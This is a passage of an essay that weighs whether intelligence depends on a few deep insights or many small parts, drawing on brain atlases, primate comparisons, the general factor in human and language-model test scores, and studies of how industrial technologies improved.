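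Kimberly Siletti of the Karolinska Institute and her colleagues surveyed the rest of the brain in the same way. They sampled more than three million nuclei from about a hundred sites in three donors' brains and, as the Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* records, sorted them into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. They found far more types of neuron in the brain stem and hypothalamus than in the cortex. The brain stem controls functions such as breathing and heartbeat, and the hypothalamus regulates hunger and body temperature. Siletti told Axios that this finding surprised the team a little and probably reflects how complex the brain stem's circuits are (*New brain map reveals thousands of cell types*, 2023).

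A loose group of neurons, most of them from outside the cortex, accounts for 1,145 of the 3,313 subclusters. The team found 147 of the group's subclusters in a small relay station in the brain stem that handles taste, breathing and temperature. This relay station does not directly enable people to do algebra. If a large variety of cell types indicates many special-purpose circuits, most of those circuits seem to serve functions that humans share with other animals.

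Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that intelligence has a fairly simple core. In his view the cortex runs much the same learning procedure throughout, while the brain stem and hypothalamus supply inborn drives and reflexes that steer it. People have used the same cortex for algebra, chess and spaceflight, none of which their distant ancestors did. Natural selection can't have prepared a separate circuit for each, so a general procedure must account for much of these abilities. On this view AI researchers could one day find that procedure and need to copy little else.

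His argument about recent skills seems strong only up to a point, because individuals did not invent those skills on their own. A child learns algebra from teachers, who learned it from books that many generations of mathematicians wrote. The example shows that the cortex can learn algebra, but very few people could have invented it alone.

Uniform cells could also carry out different procedures. A computer chip contains very few kinds of transistor, and the way they connect determines whether it decodes video or encrypts messages. Jorstad and colleagues measured which genes were active and which cells were present, but not how individual neurons were connected. Some parts of the cortex also appear to be specialised. People who lose a particular patch have lasting trouble recognising faces, and Zador cites monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw any.

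Byrnes's division also leaves open how much of the brain stem is needed for intelligence. A child who had no interest in other people would learn much less from them, however good the cortex's learning procedure was. If a learner needs many such drives, a designer has to supply them or find substitutes.

Counts of cell types are a poor measure of components. A similar atlas of the mouse brain has about 5,300 clusters, more than the human atlas, but no one concludes from this that mice have more complicated minds. The counts depend on how many cells researchers sample and how finely they sort them.

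### A larger primate brain

The difference between people and other apes might be mostly a matter of brain size. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons. In *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012), she argued that this is the number to expect in a primate brain that large. Gorillas and orangutans have about a third as many neurons, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

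The human cortex is large, but it does not hold an unusual share of the brain's neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* compares the number of neurons in the cortex with the number in the rest of the brain. The human ratio was as expected for a primate, and some other primates had a higher one. The paper suggests that human ancestors overcame an energy limit that keeps other apes from supporting a larger brain.

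If adding more neurons of the same kind was enough to get from ape to human intelligence, then that step took no new insight. This would support the few-insights view, because a design that keeps improving as it grows may well rest on general principles. It would also support Hanson, on the other side, who doubted that humans had gained any great architectural advantage over chimpanzees.

The number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, though, and where they are evidently matters too. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, leaving only about 6 billion in the rest of the brain.

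A scaled-up brain could also contain small changes that a cell count would miss. Jorstad (2023) compared humans with other primates and found that the cell types in one area of the cortex had changed little over about 40 million years, and that great apes have these cells in the same proportions and positions. Yet in every species, hundreds of genes had changed their activity in particular cell types, especially genes involved in communication between cells. Some of these changes may matter a great deal for thinking and others not at all, but we can't tell which by counting them.

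### Culture instead of architecture

In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson instead attributed human success mainly to the ability to accumulate insights through culture. Chimpanzees have some culture, but language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, and people had more use for it because they had free hands and ranged more widely. He thought culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and large ones after that. If so, a small difference between two species could have led to a huge difference in what they achieved, much as one more layer of bricks was enough for Fermi's pile to sustain a chain reaction.

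The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has also argued that people owe their success largely to know-how that groups build up over generations, far more than any one person could work out in a lifetime. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further, arguing that people also learn some of their ways of thinking from one another, including how to imitate and how to work out what others believe. If she is right, some of what looks like inborn architecture is learned content.

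Hanson also argued from population growth. He wrote that whatever first set humans apart did not immediately let them support a larger population, but only made the population they could support grow faster. He saw the same pattern in the farming and industrial revolutions, and concluded that any improvements in the brain must have helped mainly with spreading innovations. This evidence is rather indirect, because a change that made individuals cleverer might also have taken many generations to increase the population.

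*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports a more direct test of whether humans are more intelligent across the board or have a specific set of social skills for taking part in a culture. The researchers tested 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. They chose children too young to have learned to read or gone to school. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, the apes were between 3 and 21 years old and the tests took five hours.

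The battery had 16 tasks, some about the physical world and others about dealing with other individuals. *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) describes one social task in which an experimenter showed how to get a prize out of a tube. The children followed the example, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it. Children and chimpanzees performed very similarly on the physical tasks, but the children did much better than both kinds of ape on the social tasks.

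This result favours the cultural account, because a general improvement in the brain's architecture should have put the children ahead on both kinds of task. But the children were toddlers, and an advantage in reasoning about the physical world might appear only later. The apes also had to learn from a member of another species, while the children watched a fellow human, which could explain part of the gap on the social tasks.

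Later results raise doubts about how much of intelligence the battery measures. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which performed largely on par with the apes. Ravens also matched great apes on a range of physical and social tasks in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. If the tasks barely separate apes from monkeys, they might also miss real differences between apes and children.

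Yudkowsky replied to the cultural account by saying that people have raised apes in human surroundings and none became a scientist. His example was Kanzi, a bonobo he mistakenly called a chimpanzee. As an infant, Kanzi learned to communicate with people by watching researchers try to teach his mother. Yudkowsky found this amazing, but pointed out that Kanzi did not go on to do science. He again used his phone number comparison, saying that 90% of a human is not 90% of a scientist.

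Hanson answered that most animals can't be raised to be anything in human society, because people have managed to domesticate only a tiny fraction of species. He thought chimpanzees were clever enough for many jobs but wouldn't reliably take orders. When Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson said they could certainly do a lot, and that many laboratory roles don't require much intelligence. He added in his post that people with low IQs can't work at the top levels of society either, and that there is no reason to think they lack a special piece of architecture.

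Chimpanzees' lack of domestication may well explain why they don't do simple jobs such as stacking shelves. It explains less well why Kanzi, a bonobo who was willing to learn from people, still fell far short of an ordinary child. Something about his brain limited how much human culture he could absorb. That could be a missing mechanism for language, too few neurons, or a weaker interest in what others know, but we can't tell which from one unusual ape.

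The cultural account therefore still needs some difference between human and ape brains, as Hanson accepted when he granted that an architectural change might have made culture possible. Some evidence suggests that social life and individual intelligence evolve together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo orangutans from Sumatra, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary ones from Borneo, kept in similar conditions. The Sumatran apes were better at solving problems. Forss and colleagues take this to mean that selection for learning from others also improves the ability to learn alone, in which case culture and architecture are not really competing explanations.

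Hanson's main question to Yudkowsky was how many more changes there are like the one that made culture possible. The history of apes and humans contains only one clear example, which is too few to estimate how many others remain. That example does suggest that a modest change can have very large effects when it lets a species draw on a growing stock of knowledge. But that knowledge took a great many people thousands of years to collect, and a chimpanzee with a slightly better brain would not have had it.

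## Does a general factor in test scores show that ability has one cause?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for instance, is likely to be better than average at picturing an object from another angle. Yudkowsky cited this pattern as one of his reasons for thinking that powerful insights into the architecture of thinking remain undiscovered. If a single quality makes some people better at everything, a designer who understood it might be able to build a machine with much more of it.

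The psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904. Kovacs and Conway (2016) write in *Process Overlap Theory* that hundreds of studies have found it since, and that it may be the most replicated result in psychology. However, *g versus c* notes that real collections of test results often contain some correlations close to zero or negative.

### How researchers extract the factor

Spearman proposed that all the tests correlate because each depends partly on one hidden quantity, which he called g and psychologists now call the general factor. They estimate it with factor analysis, which starts from a table of the correlations between every pair of tests. Each test gets a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. If g is the only thing that two tests have in common, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should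 correlate at 0.56. Factor analysis finds the loadings whose products come closest to the correlations in the table.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance in its scores (how much they differ from person to person) that the factor explains, so a loading of 0.8 means 64%. Across a varied set of tests, Kovacs and Conway put the usual share at 40% or 50%, and *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40% to 60%. Narrower abilities and measurement error account for the rest. For example, vocabulary and reading comprehension scores correlate more strongly than their loadings on g would predict, so most psychologists now add verbal, spatial and other factors below the general one.

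This result is partly algebra. Whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, factor analysis produces a general factor with a positive loading for every test. To see how large this factor would be by chance, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), had a computer generate random positive correlations between five imaginary tests a thousand times. On average, one factor explained 47% of the variance. The share falls as tests are added (it was 43% with six), so 47% is too high a benchmark for long IQ batteries, but a factor that explains nearly half the variance is clearly less remarkable than it sounds.

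Shalizi also applied the method to different models of car. Two factors accounted for 83% of the variation in ten attributes. The leading factor was roughly size, since bigger cars weigh more, carry more passengers and get fewer miles to the gallon. Cars therefore have a general factor, but knowing that some cars are bigger than others would not be enough for an engineer to build a car.

### Hanson's explanations

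In his post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson gave three ways abilities could be correlated without any special architecture. One was assortative mating, the tendency of people to have children with partners like themselves. If people who are good with words often marry people who are good with numbers, their children will tend to inherit both advantages, even if the two abilities are unrelated in the brain. Abilities might also complement one another, so that being good at one task makes a person better at others. Or people might differ in some overall resource, such as a feature of brain chemistry that affects every task.

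An overall resource would be a single cause, but not an insight in Yudkowsky's sense. Better fuel may make one car faster than another of the same model, but knowing about the fuel does not tell anyone how to design an engine.

### One factor from thousands of parts

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in the 1910s that a general factor can appear without a general cause. In his model, a mind has N elements, which he called bonds without committing himself to what they were. People vary in the strength of each bond independently of the others. One test draws at random on a fraction p of the bonds, and another on a fraction q. A person's score is the total strength of the bonds that the test uses.

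If each element contributes one unit of variance, the first test has a variance of pN and the second a variance of qN. The second test uses a fraction q of all the elements, including about that fraction of the ones in the first test, so the two tests share about pqN elements. Only the shared elements make the scores rise and fall together, which means that the covariance is also pqN. To get the correlation, divide the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances:

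r = pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

Two tests that each use half the elements will correlate at 0.5. If one test uses 90% of the elements and the other uses 40%, the tests will correlate at 0.6.

The expected correlation does not depend on N. It is the same for a mind with 50 elements as for one with 50,000, so we cannot infer the number of elements from the correlations between tests. A single cause would also produce the same pattern of correlations, because √(pq) is the product of √p and √q, which behave exactly like two tests' loadings on g. If every test in a battery used 45% of the elements, a researcher would find a general factor that explained 45% of the variance, which is about what researchers find in people.

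Shalizi ran a version of this model with 2,766 independent abilities and eleven tests, the number in a widely used IQ battery of the time. Each test drew on between 232 and 882 abilities, some of them from a shared pool of 500, and only three abilities contributed to all eleven tests. He generated scores for a thousand imaginary people and found a single factor that explained 48% of the variance, though this was high by chance, and the average over a thousand fresh runs was 29%. The scores also passed a standard check for a single factor, which real intelligence tests fail. Shalizi considered this the model's biggest problem and suspected that tests that sampled the pool less evenly would give more realistic results.

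In *A gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) argues that an element which can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson merely assumed g in pieces and then recovered it. He adds that a hard problem has steps that depend on one another, and that something has to divide up the work and put the results together, which Thomson's adding up of elements does not describe.

The need for coordination is a good reason to think that a mind has some organising architecture. But the objection to separate pieces does not support the view that intelligence rests on a few insights. If test scores fit a general ability made of thousands of separate pieces as well as they fit an undivided one, the scores are no reason to prefer the undivided one.

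The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck argued that if every test draws on a large random sample of one pool, damage to part of the brain should lower performance on nearly everything, yet some patients lose one specific ability and keep the rest. Kovacs and Conway use similar evidence against Spearman's view. If people relied on one general ability for both vocabulary and mental rotation, an injury could not take away only one of these skills, but in some patients it does. This evidence counts against both a fully shared pool and a single shared faculty, and fits better with a brain that has many specialised parts along with some that many tasks use.

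### Abilities that help one another

In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed that abilities start out uncorrelated and become correlated because each helps the others to grow. A better short-term memory, for instance, helps a child develop better strategies for solving problems, and those strategies help the child use short-term memory more efficiently. They called this mutualism and borrowed the mathematics from ecological models of species that benefit one another.

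In the simplest case there are two abilities, x and y. Without y, x grows quickly at first and then levels off at a limit K, which differs from person to person. Ability y adds to this growth. If a is the growth rate and m is the strength of y's effect, x changes at the rate ax(1 − x/K) + amxy/K. Growth stops when this rate is zero, at x = K + my. Each ability ends up at its own limit plus a fraction of the other ability.

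If m is 0.3, someone whose limits are both 100 will end up with both abilities at about 143. If their first limit were 120 instead, the first ability would reach about 165, and the second would rise to about 149 even though its own limit was still 100. If the two limits vary equally and independently across a population, the finished abilities will correlate at 2m/(1 + m²), which is about 0.55.

This is much like Hanson's suggestion that abilities complement one another, and it can produce the same test scores as Spearman's theory. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that if all the abilities help one another equally, the model implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings.

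Following people over time is a better test, because mutualism predicts that people who are ahead in one ability will later gain more in another. Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested this in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017). They studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart on average. Those with larger vocabularies at the start improved more at reasoning, and those who reasoned better at the start gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model described the changes better than a model in which g drove both abilities.

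Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8. They also used simulated data to check that their method would favour a rival model if that model were correct. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* reports similar results in children aged 7 to 13, including those with language disorders.

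These results make it likely that abilities help one another, although the studies followed only two abilities and did not try to change either. Something else, such as good teaching, could have improved first one and then the other. The size of the effect is also uncertain, and mutual help could be strengthening correlations that already had another cause.

### Processes that many tests share

Kovacs and Conway offer an explanation closer to Thomson's, called process overlap theory, which replaces his random sampling with a definite pattern. Every test uses some processes specific to its subject, such as verbal or spatial ones, and some executive processes for keeping a goal in mind, directing attention and suppressing wrong answers. Many kinds of test use the executive processes, so different tests share these more than they share the specific ones.

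In Thomson's model, a strong element can make up for a weak one. Kovacs and Conway allow this only within a domain. Across domains, they multiply the chances of success, as Kremer did with the qualities of tasks in his model of production. Suppose a question requires both verbal and executive processes, and a person has a 90% chance of managing the verbal part but a 50% chance of managing the executive part. The chance of a correct answer is 45%. Perfect verbal skill would raise it only to 50%, while raising the executive part to 90% would bring it to 81%. Weak executive processes can therefore lower a person's scores on every kind of test and hide that person's other strengths.

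The neuroscientist John Duncan and his colleagues observed failures of this kind in an experiment that Kovacs and Conway describe. People watched two streams of letters and digits on a screen and read aloud the letters from one stream. Near the end of each trial, a sign indicated which stream to follow from then on. Some people ignored the sign, though they had understood the instructions and could repeat them correctly afterwards. Almost everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average on a reasoning test (under about 85 on an IQ scale) did this, but very few of those who scored above average did.

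The theory predicts that tests will correlate more strongly when they demand more attention, and also among people with weak executive processes. Thomson's model implies that the correlations would disappear if psychologists could design tests that shared no elements. In the mutualism model, the correlations should grow during childhood as abilities affect one another. The psychologist Gilles Gignac argued that this prediction fails because g is stable from about age three. The 2017 paper on network models reports that its first author and Kan have since disputed Gignac's premise.

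If g has one cause, researchers should be able to find it, and the correlations between test scores should vanish among people who are equal in it. So far, no candidate comes close to explaining those correlations. Kovacs and Conway call the condition of the brain's long-distance wiring promising, but it accounts for only about 10% of the differences in g. Tredoux puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence at about 0.4, which would account for 16% of the differences in intelligence.

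Several explanations could be true at once. Kovacs and Conway favour a fairly small number of causes. They cite calculations by the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who concluded that g comes from a limited number of independent processes, rather than from one or an almost endless number. Detterman also found that very simple mental tasks each correlate with g but hardly with one another. But his result is at best a count of the processes in which people differ, and the brain may have many others.

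### Thousands of genetic differences

Geneticists have found very many causes for these differences. In a genome-wide association study, they compare the DNA of many people at millions of places and look for variants that are slightly more common among people with a higher score or more schooling. Jeanne Savage and colleagues (2018) did this for intelligence with about 270,000 people and found 205 regions of the genome linked to test scores. The variants' combined effects predicted at most about 5% of the differences in intelligence among other people.

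Years of schooling are easier to record than intelligence, so researchers can use larger samples. James Lee and colleagues (2018) studied 1.1 million people and found 1,271 genetic variants associated with schooling. Each copy of a typical variant was associated with less than two extra weeks of schooling. With about three million people, Aysu Okbay and colleagues (2022) found 3,952 variants, and a score that combined variants from across the genome explained 12% to 16% of the differences in schooling. The score's association with schooling fell by about half when they accounted for the parents' scores. They also found that couples resembled each other genetically far more than their similar schooling could explain, which lends some support to Hanson's suggestion about mating.

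Thousands of tiny genetic effects on schooling do not show that intelligence has many components. Geneticists have found about 12,000 variants that affect height, so a trait can have many genetic influences without depending on many insights. Many genes could all influence one thing, such as how efficiently neurons signal. Schooling also depends on health, persistence and family circumstances, as well as on ability. Natural selection tends to remove variants that do a lot of harm, so most common variants would have small effects whichever view was correct.

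Evidence that g is partly heritable does not support Spearman's theory either. Shalizi points out that if thousands of independent abilities are each heritable, any sum of them will be heritable too.

### What people do not differ in

Nine years before the debate, Yudkowsky himself gave a strong reason not to infer the brain's design from differences in IQ. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he argued that nearly everyone in a species must share its complex organs. His reason, which he repeated at Jane Street, was that an organ that needs many genes will rarely come together unless nearly everyone has each of them. He called the remaining differences between people a "surface froth" and wrote that AI researchers should try to understand what separates a human from an amoeba, not what makes one human slightly smarter than another.

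If he was right in 2002, the general factor only weakly supports his 2011 argument. It might still give some support, because if a small difference in one part of the brain improves performance on every test, then every test depends on that part, and someone who understood it might be able to improve it a great deal. But the models of Thomson and of van der Maas and colleagues produce the same test scores without any such part.

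Kovacs and Conway give an example of how a task can require an ability that doesn't explain differences in scores. In the example, a person has to spot the rule behind a pattern of coloured shapes. Nobody can solve the puzzle without telling the colours apart, yet colour vision explains none of the differences in scores among people with normal sight, because all of them see the colours well enough. Among people with impaired colour vision, it might explain most of the differences. Factor analysis similarly misses every part of the mind that works well enough in everyone who takes the test.

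### The general factor in language models

Language models vary far more than people do, and they do not all share one inherited design. Once there were enough models, researchers could treat each one as a test-taker and apply the same methods.

Burnell and colleagues did so in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), using results from 29 models. They found three related factors, for comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension accounted for the largest part of the tests' shared variance, about a third. It also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count.

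In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found a much stronger general factor. It explained 65.6% of the variance across 12 tests, and its highest loading, 0.96, was for mathematics. A single factor did not fit the scores well, so they added a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. They left open whether the general factor reflected general intelligence or just achievement, meaning how much a model had learned.

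Later studies with more models have mostly agreed that one factor dominates. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) analysed about a hundred models and found that a single dimension explained about 80% of the variation in their scores on standard benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

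In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, found a general dimension and a smaller second one. The second separated models that were good at long tasks but weaker with images from models with the opposite strengths. He named it "Claudiness" after the Anthropic models that scored highest on it.

The general factor is larger in language models than in people, but this is not good evidence that language models have a more unified intelligence. The models in these studies differ greatly in size, and a larger model with more training usually does better on almost everything. A psychologist who gave the same tests to people aged three to thirty would also find a very large general factor, most of it due to age.

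Suppose that differences in model size contribute 3 units of variance to the scores on every test, and that each test has 1 more unit that is specific to it and unrelated to size. Any two tests will correlate at 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, and one factor will explain 75% of the variance. If a researcher tests only models of the same size, the correlations disappear. The 75% therefore depends partly on how wide a range of model sizes the researcher chose.

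Ruan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Within a family of models that one developer trained in the same way, scores on the main dimension rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. Compute is therefore close to being the single cause of the differences within a family. But more compute could raise scores by giving a model many separate skills or by giving it one general procedure that it uses for everything, and the correlations would look the same in both cases.

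Training data could have a similar effect. Developers train their models on much the same web pages, books and computer code, and a model trained on more of it learns more law, chemistry and programming at once. Developers also try to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks, so a newer model tends to beat an older one on all of them. Many models are also modified versions of others, so 156 models provide much less independent evidence than 156 people would.

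Researchers have tried to rule out some of these explanations. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), one factor explained 81.5% of the variance in creativity scores for 83 models across six domains. When the researchers statistically removed differences in fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), one factor still explained 76.8%. They concluded that creativity is not just general ability. But a reasoning score reflects a model's size and training only roughly, so removing it could leave much of their influence in place. Comparing models trained with the same compute and data would be a stricter test.

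### Uneven abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They gave each model a mark out of ten for each of ten abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, vision and memory, rather than studying how scores vary together. They took the list from a leading theory of human abilities, which came largely from factor analysis.

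OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 out of 100 in total, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories, a deficit that would leave a person needing constant care.

Such gaps are compatible with a strong general factor. If every model scores zero on an ability, scores on that ability cannot correlate with anything, and factor analysis will leave it out, just as it leaves out colour vision among people who all see well. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the mark for mathematics rose from four to ten while the mark for storing memories stayed at zero. Whatever OpenAI did to improve mathematics did not provide memory storage, which might need one new idea, several, or just engineering that nobody had yet finished.

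## Do technologies improve through a few large steps or many small ones?

Economists have spent decades studying how much progress in older industries came from big new ideas and how much from gradual improvement. Hanson gave their findings as his first reason for doubting that powerful insights into the architecture of thinking remain undiscovered. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that most of the value in innovation comes from many small advances, and that more useful and widely applicable innovations are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. Because intelligence covers "basically all mental tasks", he expected progress in it to follow the same pattern.

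In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he recalled a chart of the best locomotive available at each date since about 1800. The line was uneven, but its largest jumps made up only a small part of the total gain. He thought the same was true of the tools that people, firms and nations rely on, because most of their combined value lies in specific tools and little in the most general ones. If a general tool holds 1% of the total value, a 20% improvement to it adds only 0.2% to the total.

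Hanson argues from a premise about innovation in general to a conclusion about intelligence. A fair amount of evidence supports the premise, though that evidence is less tidy than he suggests in his summary.

### Rayon and gasoline

Hollander (1965), in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, studied DuPont's rayon plants. DuPont gave him free access to thirty years of detailed cost records and to the people who knew the plants. He concluded that technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the gains in efficiency.

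Hollander also divided the technical changes into major and minor ones, counting a change as minor if people skilled in the field could have worked it out without much difficulty. At most of the plants, the minor changes together saved more money than the major ones. This comes close to supporting Hanson's view, because a change that any competent engineer could have made is hardly a deep insight. But Hollander classified changes by difficulty, so a single minor change could still have saved a lot of money. He also suspected that the minor changes would eventually have run out without earlier major ones.

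The economist John Enos studied oil refining at about the same time. Refiners use a process called cracking to break the large molecules in heavy oil into the smaller ones in gasoline. Standard Oil of Indiana began doing this commercially with heat and pressure in 1913, and later processes used catalysts. Enos compared the savings from first adopting a new process with the savings from later improvements to it. New processes cut costs by about 1.5% a year on average, and later improvements cut them by about 4.5% a year.

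Enos's comparison probably makes new ideas look less valuable than they were, because a new process has to compete with an old one that engineers have been refining for years. Suppose engineers have reduced the cost of an old process from $100 to $60 and cannot reduce it further. A new process starts at $55, and they gradually bring it down to $25. The new process gets credit for saving $5, and improvements get credit for the other $70. But without the new process, the cost would have stayed at $60, so $35 of the $75 saving depended on it.

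### What made solar panels cheap

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, examined the standard kind of solar panel, which is made from thin slices of silicon called wafers. In 2015 dollars, these panels cost $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012.

Kavlak and her co-authors wrote an equation that gives the cost per watt from variables such as the price of silicon and the size of the factory. Some variables multiply one another, so they used logarithms to separate each variable's effect on the cost. They did this separately for the costs of silicon, other materials and running the factory. One of the variables, efficiency, nearly doubled, which lowered all three parts of the cost per watt.

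| Variable | Change from 1980 to 2012 | Share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (the fraction of sunlight that becomes electricity) | 8% to 15.2% | 23% |
| Materials other than silicon | Cheaper per unit of area | 21% |
| Price of silicon | $126 to $26 per kilogram | 16% |
| Amount of silicon | Wafers went from 500 to 180 micrometres thick, with less waste | 14% |
| Area of each wafer | 90 to 243 square centimetres | 11% |
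| Size of a typical factory | 1 to 1,000 megawatts of panels a year | 11% |
| Yield (the fraction of output that is not faulty) | 75% to 95% | 7% |

An eighth variable, for the general level of factory costs such as wages and electricity, raised the total slightly. The other seven contributed fairly equally, so their effective number was about six. Kavlak and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the cost fell so steadily.

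Choosing different variables, or defining them differently, could give a less even result. Nemet, in *Solar Photovoltaics*, attributes about a third of the fall to efficiency, though he agrees no single cause predominates. In an earlier study, he credited larger factories with 46% of the fall between 1980 and 2001, while Kavlak and her co-authors put their share at 8% for the same years. They included materials other than silicon, which he had left out, and assumed that a larger factory reduces only some of the costs.

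Counting in dollars also gives most of the weight to the early years. The fall from $29.07 to $4.08 accounts for 89% of the dollars saved, but only about 60% of the logarithmic fall. Factory size mattered most after 2001, when it accounted for 36% of the fall. If the two periods are weighted by their logarithmic falls, larger factories and better efficiency each contribute about a fifth of the total.

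Even the most careful division of this kind counts variables, though, and one variable can cover several ideas. Efficiency, for example, rose because manufacturers added coatings that reflect less light, textured the surface of the wafers and made several other changes. Kavlak and her co-authors also estimated that 59% of the fall in cost came from research and development, 22% from economies of scale and 7% from learning by doing, which they defined as small improvements that come from repeating routine production. Small steps in the sense of tinkering on the factory floor therefore contributed rather little to the fall. Research can also advance in small steps, but the 59% figure doesn't measure the size of individual results.

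Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025), in *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, searched the technical literature for individual innovations since 1970 that had changed at least one variable in a cost equation, and asked industry experts to check the list. They found 81. About half concerned the panels, and the rest concerned other parts of a solar installation, such as wiring, mounting and permits. The list includes wire saws that cut thinner wafers and faster procedures for approving permits. According to MIT's *Surprisingly diverse innovations led to dramatically cheaper solar panels*, city governments, US states and professional associations developed many of the non-panel innovations.

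The researchers warn against reading much into the number 81, though it may look like good evidence for Hanson. They chose the innovations partly by judgement, and some certainly mattered more than others. They also merged small steps that served the same goal. For example, the entry for Czochralski growth, a method of pulling a single large crystal out of molten silicon, includes improvements to the rod that pulls the crystal, the use of seed crystals to set its orientation and optical sensors to control its diameter.

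The researchers did not measure how much each of the 81 innovations saved, but the 2018 figures set a rough limit for some of them. No variable accounted for more than 23% of the fall in the cost of panels, so an innovation that worked through only one variable can't have contributed more than that. The limit does not apply to the several innovations that worked through two or more variables.

Many of the innovations also came from outside the solar industry. Czochralski growth came from semiconductor makers, and others came from electronics, metallurgy and the petroleum industry. An advance that looks modest in the history of solar panels may have been a large one in the industry that made it. A study of one industry's costs will therefore tend to understate how much big ideas contributed to that industry.

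### A model of blind tinkering

The cost of solar panels fell by about 20% each time the total amount ever produced doubled. Many other technologies have improved at a similar rate. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) showed that blind trial and error can produce this pattern without any large ideas.

In their model, a technology has n components, which can be parts of a machine or steps in a process. One step might be to move a box across a room, which a factory could do with a forklift or a conveyor belt. Each component has a cost, and the technology's cost is the sum of these. Changing one component affects its own cost and the costs of d − 1 others.

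Each attempt at an improvement starts with a component chosen at random. The model then draws new random costs for all d of the components that it affects. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, the model keeps them, and otherwise the old costs stay. After many attempts, the total cost c depends on the number of attempts t as follows:

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. It equals 1 when every cost between zero and some maximum is equally likely.

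The formula is easiest to understand when γ and d are both 1. If a component costs half the maximum, a random replacement has a one in two chance of being cheaper. If it costs a hundredth of the maximum, the chance is one in a hundred. A successful attempt still halves the cost on average, but successes become rarer as the cost falls, so each halving takes about twice as many attempts as the one before.

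When components depend on one another, a change has to work for all of them together. If d is 3, an attempt's chance of success is proportional to the cube of the cost, so halving the cost makes success eight times rarer. By the formula, the cost is then proportional to t^(−1/3), so each doubling of the number of attempts multiplies it by 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79. A technology that starts at $100 would cost $79 after one doubling, $63 after two and $50 after three. This 21% drop per doubling is close to the 20% for solar panels. If d were 10, each doubling would reduce the cost by only 7%, and halving it would take about a thousand times as many attempts.

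The number of components does not appear in the exponent. A design with more parts takes longer to settle into the trend, but then improves at the same rate as one with fewer parts, as long as each change affects the same number of other parts. If minds resembled the technologies in the model, a steady rate of improvement would be some evidence of how closely their parts depend on one another, but not of how many parts they have.

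In real designs, some components affect more components than others do. An engineer can improve a component by changing it directly or by changing another component that affects it, and the easiest of these options determines how fast it improves. The component that is hardest to improve, even by its easiest option, holds back the whole technology. McNerney and colleagues simulated several designs with seven components. In one, four components were equally slow to improve, and the total cost fell fairly steadily. In another, a single component was much slower than the others and came to account for most of the cost. The total hardly changed for long periods, then dropped sharply whenever that component improved.

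Every change in both designs was a random draw, so long pauses and sudden drops do not show that anybody had a great idea. They may only show that one part of the design was a bottleneck. The model also isn't evidence that great ideas are unimportant, because it leaves them out. The researchers acknowledge that a designer who uses scientific knowledge should do better than random search, and that real engineers often change which components depend on one another. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that no model of this type includes the exchange between science and technology.

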